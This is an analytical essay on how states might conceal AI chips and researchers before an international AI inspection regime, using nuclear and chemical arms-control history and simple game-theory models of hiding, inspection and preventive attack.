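# How states hide AI chips and researchers before an international inspection regime begins

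## What inspectors would count, and why the first declaration matters

An inspection regime is an agreement under which outside inspectors check what states have declared and look for anything they have left out. Nuclear material and chemical weapons have had such regimes for decades. Researchers and some politicians have proposed the same for artificial intelligence (AI), with inspectors who would count, monitor or seal the specialised chips that the most capable systems depend on. Governments see any such regime coming, often years ahead. A government that wants to keep an advantage over a rival can therefore hide some of its chips and researchers before inspectors have the right to look for them, and the rival can do the same.

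In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, a commentary on a possible safety pact, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and sets a lower target of making cheating so easy to detect, and so damaging to the cheater, that complying is the better choice. Even that target is hard to meet when a state cheats before the agreement starts, because no inspector is there to see it.

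No inspection regime for AI exists as of December 2026, so nobody has observed a state hiding AI chips from inspectors. The evidence on hiding before inspections comes from nuclear and chemical programmes. The evidence on AI is limited to estimates, models, and the behaviour of companies and governments under export controls (legal limits on selling chips abroad).

### What frontier AI work uses

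"Frontier" AI means the most capable systems of the day. To train one, a developer runs a very large body of text, code and images through a program and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the output is good. This takes tens of thousands of chips weeks or months. More chips then run the finished model for its users, and researchers need others for the experiments that guide the next training run. All this capacity is usually called compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one H100, a chip the American company Nvidia released in 2022, so a newer chip that does two and a half times the work counts as 2.5.

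Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but small ones may not be. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, or roughly double that including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs something like 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and its substations and cooling plant show up in satellite pictures. A site with 5,000 needs about 7 megawatts, which is an unremarkable load for a factory.

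Researchers are the other scarce input. Perhaps a few hundred people at each leading company know how to plan and carry out a frontier training run, and much of what they know is unwritten.

Proposals for limits on AI usually start from the chips, largely because everything else is harder to count. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive that anyone can buy. People carry ideas in their heads, and every other industry uses electricity too. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, frontier training needs a lot of them, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Sales through so few companies leave records. Partly for such reasons, some lawyers are optimistic too.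 *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Counting chips has at least two weaknesses as a way of limiting AI. First, foreign sellers' records cover only the chips a country buys, so they reveal less about its total as it makes more of its own. China is trying to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can get under licence, while they worked on a domestic alternative that he thought was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Second, training methods improve, so a given level of capability takes fewer chips each year. A stock that seems too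 small to matter when a state hides it may matter a good deal three years later, although by then the chips will be old and some will have failed.

### How a regime begins

The entry date is the day when a state must declare its holdings and inspections can begin. The notice period runs from when the state first expects the regime until the entry date. Anyone can look up the entry date, but the start of the notice period is harder to determine because it depends on when officials came to expect the regime.

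States can have years to prepare before their first declaration is due. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms, opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. A government that signed on the first day knew the exact text of its future obligations for more than four years before the convention took effect, and the negotiations before that had lasted over a decade. Members must submit their declarations within 30 days of the convention taking effect for them.

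A state entering the regime submits an initial declaration, which lists its materials, equipment and sites. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons submit theirs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An AI declaration would presumably list data centres, the chips in them by type and serial number, chips in storage and chip factories. It might also name research groups, though this kind of accounting suits people poorly because inspectors cannot put a seal on a researcher as they can on a server rack.

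Inspectors then have two jobs. The first is to check correctness, meaning whether the items on the list are as the state described them. Inspectors go to the listed sites, count, take samples, read the operating records, and install seals and cameras. This is laborious but straightforward, because the state has told them where to go. The second is to check completeness, meaning whether the list leaves anything out, and they must do this without being told where to look. They can compare the declared amounts with the known history of purchases and production, interview staff, and draw on national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that other governments operate without the inspected state's consent.

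If this evidence points to an undeclared building, inspectors need a right to enter it. The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory, and on paper the other member may not refuse. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Such an accusation harms the accuser's diplomatic relations, especially if the building turns out to be empty, and may reveal how the accuser got its information. If members are reluctant to use it, a right to inspect suspect sites is less useful than it appears.

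### One stock, hidden at two different times

A state's hidden stock is whatever it leaves out of its initial declaration. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and, during the notice period, moves 5,000 of them to a building that will not appear on any list. At entry it declares the other 95,000. Inspectors count 95,000 and find the declaration correct.

From then on they keep accounts, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium and plutonium:

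missing = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose the state openly adds 20,000 units and scraps 3,000 in the first year. The inspectors expect to find 95,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 112,000 units, and they count 112,000. The 5,000 hidden units are missing from both the opening stock and the closing count, so they create no discrepancy, even if the inspectors repeat the check every year.

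If the same state instead declares all 100,000 chips and takes the 5,000 afterwards, the inspectors expect 117,000 at the end of the year but count 112,000, so 5,000 are missing. The state has hidden the same number of chips and the final count is the same, but the opening figure, which the state supplied, is different. If inspectors were also watching the ports and factory gates, buying or making 5,000 extra chips after entry would be no easier, because the state would have to get each one past them and into a new building unnoticed.

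To catch chips left out of the first declaration, inspectors need their own estimate of how many the state owned before they arrived. Suppose they use old sales records and guesses about domestic production and smuggling to estimate 100,000 chips, give or take 10 per cent. A declaration of 95,000 would fall within that range, so inspectors couldn't tell whether the state had hidden any. With a margin of 2 per cent, it would fall outside the range, and the state would have to explain the difference. How many chips a state can safely leave out therefore depends heavily on how accurately outsiders can estimate its earlier stock.

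The example understates the state's difficulty in one respect. Plutonium can sit in a vault for decades, but chips are useful only while they run, and running them takes power, cooling, repairs and staff, any of whom may talk. A covert project, meaning a secret programme that uses a hidden stock and continues after the entry date, therefore produces evidence for as long as it lasts. Inspectors would have to get that evidence from intelligence or an informer, because it will not appear in the accounts.

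### What a state can do with the notice period

People tend to lump together several kinds of behaviour as "hiding". They differ in what they preserve, and some of them break no rule.

Hoarding means acquiring more than current need before a limit takes effect, and a state can do it openly. A government that buys two years' supply of chips because it expects a cap, and then lists them all when it joins the agreement, has made a correct and complete declaration. If the agreement lets members keep what they already own, that government starts with a lead that the others may not be allowed to close. Hoarding becomes concealment only when the government leaves part of the purchase off the list. But a rush of buying makes concealment easier, because outsiders' estimates are least accurate when a stock is growing fast.

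Diversion means moving chips, material or people from known work to secret work. The state doesn't have to place new orders that might attract attention, but it leaves a gap where the chips or people used to be, such as a half-empty hall or an institute whose best staff have stopped publishing. It then has to explain that gap in a way that agrees with everyone else's records.

A state cleans up old sites that inspectors are likely to visit, removing traces of past work that could contradict its declaration. This preserves no capability, but it protects the state's account of its past. Cleanup is difficult after nuclear and chemical work because particles and residues can persist for years. Computing leaves no comparable residue. The traces of a past training run are mostly records, such as logs, invoices and electricity bills, and suppliers and power companies hold copies of some of them.

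A state may also keep a research team together under civilian cover. It gives up or declares the equipment and moves the scientists as a group to a university or company, where they do legitimate work, often under the same leader. If the declaration covers only materials and sites, it can still be accurate. A team that has stayed together can restart much sooner than one that has to be recruited and trained again. While a nuclear weapons designer in a civilian post does a different job from before, AI researchers might do nearly the same work in both roles, so they could stay in practice through their civilian jobs.

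These responses combine. A covert AI project would need both a hidden stock, from hoarding or diversion, and people able to use it.

A state can also disarm early, shutting down its programme and destroying what it has before the entry date. It may have decided that the programme was not worth keeping, or it may want the benefits of membership without publicly admitting what it had. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Early disarmament looks a lot like hiding the evidence, because in both cases inspectors find an empty building and missing papers. A state that really did destroy its weapons loses its best proof of this if it destroys the records too.

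### The politics in December 2026

A notice period begins when states come to expect inspections, so current politics matters even though no government has announced negotiations on an AI inspection regime. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. When Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on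 November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne, but that is a promise about conduct and gives inspectors nothing to count. At the same gathering, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami.

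Two other initiatives make a regime conceivable. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One of its four proposed guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. This comes nearest to inspection, though the experts would check companies' safety practices, not states' stocks of chips. The effort needs the support of both the US and China, as Chatham House noted in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, which they define to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and to pause advanced development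 until a new federal agency has rules in place. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A worldwide ban would need some means of finding secret projects, so of all these initiatives the bill leads most directly to inspections. However, Cappelletti (2026), writing before the midterm elections in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing what was then a Republican-controlled Congress.

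## A two-state model of hiding before inspection

Whether a state gains by hiding chips depends on how likely the regime is, how good its inspectors are, and what the rival does. The model below includes all three. It comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. The model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and it uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

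Take two identical states that both expect an inspection regime. Before the entry date, each decides whether to declare all its chips or hide some of them, without knowing what the other has decided. Six quantities then settle the outcome:

- p is the probability that the regime arrives at all.
- c is the cost of hiding, such as secret buildings and idle chips. The state pays it whether or not the regime arrives.
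- d is the probability that inspectors find a hidden stock.
- F is the penalty if they do.
- B is the gain to a state that has the only undetected hidden stock.
- L is the loss to its rival.

The model assigns a score of zero to the outcome in which both states declare everything, and scores other outcomes relative to it. If both states have undetected stocks, their advantages cancel out. If the regime never arrives, a hidden stock brings no advantage, because the rival is free to use everything it owns.

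### When hiding pays whatever the rival does

If the rival has no undetected stock once the regime has begun, an honest state's payoff is 0, and successful hiding raises it to B. If the rival does have an undetected stock, an honest state's payoff is −L, and successful hiding raises it to 0, a gain of L. When L equals B, successful hiding is worth the same in both cases, so the state can ignore what its rival is doing.

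Hiding succeeds with probability 1 − d and fails with probability d. The regime arrives with probability p, and the cost c is certain. So:

net gain from hiding = p × [(1 − d)B − dF] − c

This is positive when (1 − d)B − dF is greater than c/p.

Let B and L both be 10, F be 20, c be 1 and p be 0.5. The condition becomes 10 − 30d > 2, so hiding is worthwhile if inspectors have less than about a 27 per cent chance of finding the stock. A fairly low chance of detection is therefore enough to deter hiding. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer who led a study of disarmament inspection in the 1950s, argued that flawless inspection was unattainable but unnecessary. The model is consistent with his view, provided that states caught hiding a stock are actually penalised.

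Now suppose d is 0.2, which puts the inspectors below the threshold. The table gives one state's average result for each pair of choices. The rival's results are the same with the roles swapped.

| The state's choice | Rival declares | Rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | 0 | −4 |
| Hide | +1 | −3 |

Hiding is better by 1 in both columns, so both states hide and each ends at −3, whereas each would have ended at 0 if both had declared. Each state is as likely to come out ahead of the other as behind, so the possible gain and loss cancel. The −3 comes from the cost of 1 and an expected penalty of 4, which is halved to 2 because the regime arrives only half the time.

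This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Reassurance doesn't help, because even a state that was certain its rival was honest would gain 1 by hiding.

States have more reason to hide as the regime becomes more likely, unless it also brings better inspectors or heavier penalties. With d at 0.2, the net gain from hiding is 4p − 1, where p is the probability of the regime. At p = 0.1 the gain is −0.6, so no state hides, because the inspections will probably never happen. The gain reaches zero at p = 0.25 and is 2.6 at p = 0.9. A lack of hiding while a treaty looks remote is therefore weak evidence about what the same governments would do once negotiators were close to a text.

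The condition depends only on the ratio c/p, so what a state gives up by hiding (c) matters as much as the probability (p). A diverted AI chip can still do useful work in its secret building, so a state may give up less by hiding chips than by hiding missiles. If c were 0.2 instead of 1, hiding would be worthwhile at any p above 0.05.

### When suspicion alone is enough

The first example assumes that a state minds falling behind exactly as much as it likes getting ahead. Governments may well mind falling behind more, which would make L larger than B. A secret lead can be hard to use without revealing it, and a state that has honestly limited itself may think its survival is at risk if it learns of a rival's secret project.

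What the rival does now matters. Let r be the chance that the rival has an undetected stock. Successful hiding is worth B if it does not and L if it does, which makes B + r(L − B) on average. The condition for hiding gains a term:

(1 − d)B − dF + r(1 − d)(L − B) > c/p

Suppose B = 4, L = 16, F = 10, c = 1, p = 0.5 and d = 0.25. If the rival declares, r is zero and the net gain from hiding is 0.5 × (3 − 2.5) − 1 = −0.75. If the rival hides, r is 0.75, the chance that inspectors miss its stock, and the extra term adds 3.375, which raises the net gain to 2.625.

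| The state's choice | Rival declares | Rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | 0 | −6 |
| Hide | −0.75 | −3.375 |

In this model, each state does best by matching its rival, so neither has a reason to change if both declare or if both hide. Game theorists call this an assurance game because both states will declare, which is the better outcome, if each is confident enough that the other will. Wagman's argument that restraint is rational only for a side confident of the other's restraint fits this game but not the prisoner's dilemma, where a state does better by hiding whatever its rival does.

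If a state thinks its rival will hide with probability q, its net gain from hiding is −0.75 + 3.375q, which is positive when q is above about 22 per cent. So a government that thinks there is a 75 per cent chance its rival is honest would still hide. The rival would hide too, either because it saw signs of this or because it reasoned the same way. This can happen even if neither state wants an advantage, and an intelligence report that mistakes an ordinary half-empty data centre for a diversion could be enough to start it.

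Better inspection changes the game at two thresholds in this example. When d is below about 0.14, a state does better by hiding even if its rival is honest, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Between 0.14 and about 0.43, it is stable for both states to hide or for both to declare, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 0.43, a state does better by declaring whatever its rival does. In the middle range, an inspectorate with the same equipment and legal powers may work well between states that already trust each other somewhat and fail between states that don't.

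### How long a state would go on hiding chips

In the model so far, the state hides its stock in a single step. In practice, diversion takes time, and each additional month gives others another chance to notice it.

Suppose a state diverts 500 H100-equivalents a month and faces a 5 per cent risk of discovery each month. If discovered, it would lose the whole hidden stock and the project would end. After t months, the probability that the project is still undiscovered is 0.95^t, and in that case the stock is 500t. The expected stock is therefore 500t × 0.95^t.

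| Months of diversion | Stock if still secret | Chance it is still secret | Expected stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,000 | 74% | about 2,200 |
| 12 | 6,000 | 54% | about 3,200 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 36% | about 3,600 |
| 36 | 18,000 | 16% | about 2,800 |
| 48 | 24,000 | 9% | about 2,000 |

The expected stock peaks after about 20 months, when adding another month's 500 chips would increase the stock by a twentieth and the expected loss from that month's risk would cancel the gain. The peak would come after about 10 months if the monthly risk were 10 per cent, and after about 50 months if it were 2 per cent.

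A notice period longer than 20 months need not hurt the hider, who can wait and start 20 months before the entry date. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its first signatories more than four years, which is more than this state would have needed. A shorter notice period reduces the expected stock, and giving six months instead of 20 cuts it by almost 40 per cent. Uncertainty about the date also hurts the hider. If the state has timed its diversion for a date that then slips by a year, it has only a 54 per cent chance of keeping the secret for the extra twelve months.

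The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the risk of discovery stays steady for as long as the stock exists. That is plausible for running chips, which need power and staff every day. If most of the danger came from moving the chips, the state would do better to make a few large transfers and then stop, and there would be no peak at 20 months. The calculation also includes no penalty for discovery beyond losing the chips. Adding one would make the state stop sooner.

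### The green paradox

Economists have studied a similar rush in the oil and coal markets. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn 2008) argues that climate policies which tighten gradually can speed up the burning of fossil fuels, because owners who expect the policies to lower future prices will extract their stocks faster. Sinn named this effect the green paradox.

*The Green Paradox* explains that oil owners' response to a policy depends on its timing. If they expect it to cut prices by a similar amount in every period, measured in today's money, they have no reason to change their plans. If they expect a larger cut now than later, they wait. They sell early only if they expect the larger cut later. A carbon tax has this effect when it rises faster than the rate at which owners discount future income. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a tax of $10 a barrel this year and $10.50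 next year costs an owner the same in today's money. If next year's tax is $15, the owner saves more than $4 a barrel by selling now.

An inspection regime with a fixed entry date is an extreme version of a policy that tightens later, because the limits are absent one day and fully in force the next. The comparison with oil fits hoarding best, since an oil owner who pumps faster before limits arrive breaks no rule and hides nothing. The owner would do this even without a rival, because expecting the limits is reason enough. The effect is weaker for chips because, unlike oil left in the ground, a chip bought two years early is two years out of date when the limit arrives.

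Announcing a policy in advance can be worthwhile despite the green paradox. According to van der Ploeg (2016), the long-run benefits of a postponed carbon price outweigh the short-run harm if demand for fuel responds little to its price, supply responds a lot, and people give enough weight to the distant future. Otherwise the policy is counterproductive. Assessing an AI treaty would similarly require comparing the chips that states rush to acquire or hide beforehand with the chips that the treaty controls for years afterwards.

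### Why a hidden stock is worth more when less remains in the open

The gain B depends on how many chips the treaty lets each side keep openly. A state that hides 5,000 chips when each side may keep 95,000 has about 5 per cent more than its rival. If the treaty allows each side 10,000, the same 5,000 chips give it 50 per cent more. If the treaty allows none, only the hiding state has chips.

A more ambitious treaty needs inspectors who find hidden stocks more often. In the first example, they had to find a hidden stock at least 27 per cent of the time to make hiding unattractive. If deeper cuts raised B and L from 10 to 15, the minimum would rise to 37 per cent, and if B and L rose to 40, it would be 63 per cent.

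Nuclear strategists worked out in the 1950s that a small amount of plutonium adds little to a large arsenal but could be decisive against a disarmed world. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that a quantity probably too small to fill the box on the table in front of him would give world domination to any great power, if no other power had any.

By then the two sides had made so much nuclear material that nobody could account for all of it. In the early 1950s Jules Moch of France warned, almost alone, that inspectors could never be sure of tracing it, according to William Frye in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*. Even a modest percentage error in accounting for such a large stockpile could leave enough material for a great many bombs untraced. American negotiators raised the problem of accounting for past production in March 1955.

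On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union included a version of it in a formal disarmament plan submitted to a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission (United Nations, 1955). The plan conceded that, even under an agreement, there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making nuclear weapons in secret. That sentence is about secret manufacture, not existing bombs, but Frye read the plan as the first official proposal from either side to acknowledge that nobody could control the stockpiles any longer. That seems a fair reading, since material from past production could feed a secret bomb factory.

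The admission changed what both governments asked for. The Soviet plan still included the abolition of nuclear weapons but moved it to the later stages, and it proposed stationing inspectors at fixed posts on the ground to watch for preparations for a surprise attack. The United States withdrew its earlier disarmament proposals that summer and later in the year said publicly that it no longer favoured eliminating atomic weapons. By December, the difficulty of supervising their elimination had become a major source of controversy, according to a speaker in the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955). Doubt about completeness complicated the inspectors' work and also helped make total nuclear disarmament a lower priority, although critics at the time suspected that neither side had wanted it much.

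In the same issue of Daedalus, Jerome Wiesner, an electronics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised President Eisenhower on science, put the uncertainty about past production at between 50 and 500 large nuclear weapons if inspectors relied on physical evidence alone. But he argued that a treaty could tolerate more doubt if it left each side a substantial force than if it banned missiles completely, because a few hidden missiles would not be enough to destroy that force. A complete ban would need great assurance that no small secret force existed.

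In Wiesner's example, each side keeps 200 missiles in hardened underground sites. An attacker whose missiles typically land a mile from their targets would need 1,000 of them for a 90 per cent chance of leaving at most ten of the other side's intact. It may legally keep only 200, so it would have to hide 800, with warheads for all of them, which is above the top of Wiesner's range. Now suppose each side keeps only 20. Scaling down roughly in proportion, the attacker would need 100 missiles and would have to hide 80, well within the range. Wiesner warned that such calculations are very sensitive to the missiles' accuracy, but lower limits reduce the number an attacker would have to hide, whatever the exact figures.

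He therefore proposed to start with perhaps 100 to 400 large weapons on each side and to cut further as inspectors gained experience and both sides came to trust their findings. Better inspection would make a smaller force safe. Plans for limiting AI could be compared in a similar way, by the size of the hidden stock each could tolerate. The analogy is incomplete, though, because a state can use missiles that survive an attack to punish the attacker, and that threat makes a hidden force useless. A state can't retaliate with declared chips. At most, it can use them to catch up with a rival's secret project, provided it learns of the project in time.

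### Assumptions that carry the results

How often inspectors must find hidden stocks depends heavily on the penalty. In the first example, they had to find them 27 per cent of the time with F at 20, but would need to find them 80 per cent of the time if there were no penalty. Courts and sanctions may not impose much of a penalty on a state as powerful as the United States or China, so the main penalty for being caught could be that the other side leaves the agreement and resumes the race. That is a heavy penalty only for a state that values the agreement. According to Wiesner, Soviet officials in the 1950s similarly held that arms limits could work only if the large nations preferred them to an arms race, in which case those nations would comply.

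The model also treats d as fixed, but a state can partly choose it by deciding how much to hide and where. Wiesner pointed out that inspectors need only a good chance of finding one or a few secret missiles if many exist. Suppose a state spreads its chips over several buildings and inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding each. With six buildings, the chance that they find at least one is just under 27 per cent. With seven it is 30 per cent, which is enough to make hiding a losing choice in the first example. Putting everything in one building avoids this but creates a larger electrical load that satellites and power companies could detect. Small hidden stocks are therefore the hardest to deter, and whether they matter depends on how much the treaty leaves in the open.

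For convenience, the model assumes that the gains cancel out when both states hide successfully, which is doubtful for AI. If the agreement is meant to stop both sides from building something dangerous, two secret projects are worse than one. Suppose that in the first example each state loses a further 5 when both have undetected stocks. Its average result when both hide falls from −3 to −4.6, which is worse than the −4 it would get by declaring while the rival hides. Each state then wants to hide only if the other declares. However, this would restrain a government only if it believed in the shared danger, and one that thought its own secret project was safe would still act on the original payoffs.

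Finally, the model holds p constant, which assumes that hiding does not affect whether the regime arrives. But a government that detects its rival's preparations may refuse to sign the agreement. It may also attack the secret site before the stock is large enough to matter. This model leaves out that choice, though some published models of arming and inspection include it.

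## Published models of secret arming, monitoring and attack

Social scientists have modelled secret arming since the early 1960s. Their models include how often inspectors check and whether a suspicious rival attacks, two choices that the two-state model above leaves out. Most of this work is about nuclear weapons, though a few models from 2025 and 2026 deal with AI.

### Inspection games

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. The field began with arms control problems in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection games* (2002).

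In the simplest version, each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice. The inspectee complies or violates, and the inspector checks or stays at home. A violation brings the inspectee a gain of g if nobody checks and a loss of b if somebody does, while compliance brings zero. If the inspector checks with probability q, the average result of a violation is:

(1 − q)g − qb

This equals zero when q = g/(g + b). If the chance of a check is higher than that, compliance is the better choice. With g at 10 and b at 20, the threshold is about 33 per cent. With the same gain and penalty, the threshold was 27 per cent in the two-state model, where hiding also reduced the hider's payoff.

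Checking also uses the inspector's resources. An inspector who felt sure of compliance would not check, and the inspectee would then violate. If the inspector always checked, the inspectee would comply and the checks would be wasted. In equilibrium, therefore, each player randomises at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Suppose a check lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, an unchecked violation lowers it by 20, and a violation caught by a check does not lower it further. The inspectee then violates 5 per cent of the time, which leaves the inspector indifferent, and the inspector checks a third of the time.

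In this game, doubling the penalty to 40 lowers the check rate to 20 per cent but leaves the violation rate at 5 per cent, because the violation rate depends only on the inspector's own costs. If inspectors instead commit publicly to a check rate slightly above g/(g + b), the inspectee has no reason to violate. This is one argument for writing a minimum rate of inspection into a treaty. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) similarly describes the aim of the mathematics as finding a scheme that ideally induces legal behaviour.

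In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods. Suppose there are two periods, one inspection and one possible violation, and the inspectee loses as much if caught as it gains if it gets away with the violation. An inspector who always inspects in the first period lets the inspectee violate safely in the second, and one who always waits lets it violate safely in the first. The inspector does best by inspecting in the first period with probability one-third and otherwise saving the inspection for the second, but the inspectee still gains, on average, a third of the value of an unpunished violation.

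All these games assume that a check finds any violation in progress, but chips in an undeclared building are harder to find. If g is 10 and b is 20, inspectors who find the hidden chips in only half of their checks need to check two-thirds of the time. If a check finds the chips less than a third of the time, no rate of checking is enough.

### When inspections help an attacker

In inspection games, inspectors already have the right to enter. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so often refuse to let inspectors in, even though limiting arms would save both sides money.

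In one game-theoretic model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. Each period, the monitoring state either offers terms to settle their disputes or takes a costly action such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It then decides whether to invest secretly in arms, which may fail. At the start of the next period, the monitoring state receives a signal that can miss an investment but never reports one falsely. Opening up makes a miss less likely, but it may also reveal weaknesses that would help the monitoring state in a war.

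A deal with inspections must therefore meet two conditions. Inspectors must have a good enough chance of catching a cheat, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, they must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or build up its arms than keep the deal. Suppose inspections deter cheating only if they would detect it at least 60 per cent of the time, but make an attack worthwhile if they would detect it more than 40 per cent of the time. No level of inspection meets both conditions, so there is no deal, although both states would prefer one to an arms race. If an attack became worthwhile only above 80 per cent, inspections with a detection rate between 60 and 80 per cent would meet both conditions.

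In the model, the two states can always make a deal without this trade-off, however tempting it is to cheat, because the arming state can become more transparent until detection is almost certain. This assumes that the state can make itself fully transparent. A state with an undisclosed past may not be able to, since inspectors still have to know where to look.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. Comprehensive limits would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

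The trade-off is worse for capabilities that are small, resemble civilian ones or are kept near other secrets. AI chips do civilian and military work in the same racks, near model weights worth billions of dollars. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) mainly argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. It also applies the trade-off to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

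The trade-off also gives a state a defensive reason to hide chips, because an initial declaration of data centres gives rivals a list of targets. The largest sites are visible from space, so listing them reveals little about their locations, but a rival may learn something new from a declaration of small sites. A government with no wish to get ahead might leave a few small sites off the list as insurance against an attack.

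### Attacking on suspicion

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is arming may attack to be safe. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that may arm and an adversary that may strike first. If the adversary can see any investment in arms, investing would bring on a preventive war, so the state does not invest and peace holds. If the investment may go unseen, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, so it sometimes attacks a state that has not invested in arms. The paper's leading example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

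Slight suspicion may be enough to prompt an attack. Suppose a government would lose 10 units by attacking and 100 by leaving an armed rival alone. Attacking is then the better choice once the chance that the rival is armed passes 10 per cent, and a government that attacks right at that threshold will hit an unarmed rival nine times out of ten.

States sometimes deliberately encourage doubt about whether they are armed. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), a small power decides whether to invest in weapons, learns privately whether it has succeeded, and then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. Some leaders of the big power would always attack, some never would, and others, the opportunists, would attack only if they thought the small power was unarmed. An unarmed state can deter opportunists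 by refusing inspectors, because they can't be sure it is safe to attack. An armed state may also refuse inspectors, since proof of its weapons might persuade the big power that it is reckless enough to pass them to terrorists.

Forcing inspections on the small power takes this protection away. When weapons are cheap enough to be worth having, a small power that expects full disclosure always tries to get them, but one that can leave others unsure whether it has them may try less often. So the big power can be better off without inspections if the benefit of less arming outweighs the mistakes its opportunists make through ignorance.

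In Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser's *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (2017), a strong state wants to attack a weak one only if the weak state has a bomb or is close to one. The weak state first chooses whether to build a bomb and, if it doesn't, whether to open its facilities to prove it. If the facilities stay closed, the strong state receives an intelligence signal of known accuracy and decides whether to attack. The strong state does not know how much the weak state's leaders object to opening up, and some leaders would rather be attacked than lose face by letting inspectors in.

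In the model's numerical example, intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time, and nine out of ten weak states are of the stubborn type. A stubborn state has an 82 per cent chance of building a bomb. The strong state always attacks when intelligence indicates a bomb. When intelligence indicates none, it still attacks 37.5 per cent of the time, because it knows that the intelligence is often wrong and that stubborn states usually build. A stubborn state that has built nothing therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked. About 11 per cent of all attacks hit a state without a bomb.

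Better intelligence makes the strong state less aggressive. Above a certain accuracy, it never attacks after a signal that there is no bomb, and often holds back even after a signal that there is one. (The article gives this threshold as 82 per cent in its example, but its formula gives 86.) The weak state is then less likely to build a bomb, so the strong state suspects an error when its spies report one. Both sides gain, and the weak state might want to leak accurate information about itself. A follow-up, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), adds the possibility that the suspected state wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. In that model too, the strong state may attack an unarmed state after intelligence correctly indicates that it has no bomb.

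Hidden AI chips fit this second pair of models better than they fit the idea of deterrence by doubt. A secret bomb might make an attacker hesitate, but a state can't retaliate with an AI system that is still being trained, so suspicion of a secret training run mainly gives a rival a reason to act early. The problem is worse for AI than in the models by Jelnov and colleagues, where an innocent state can prove its innocence by opening its facilities. A government could open every data centre on its list and still not prove that the list was complete.

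### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

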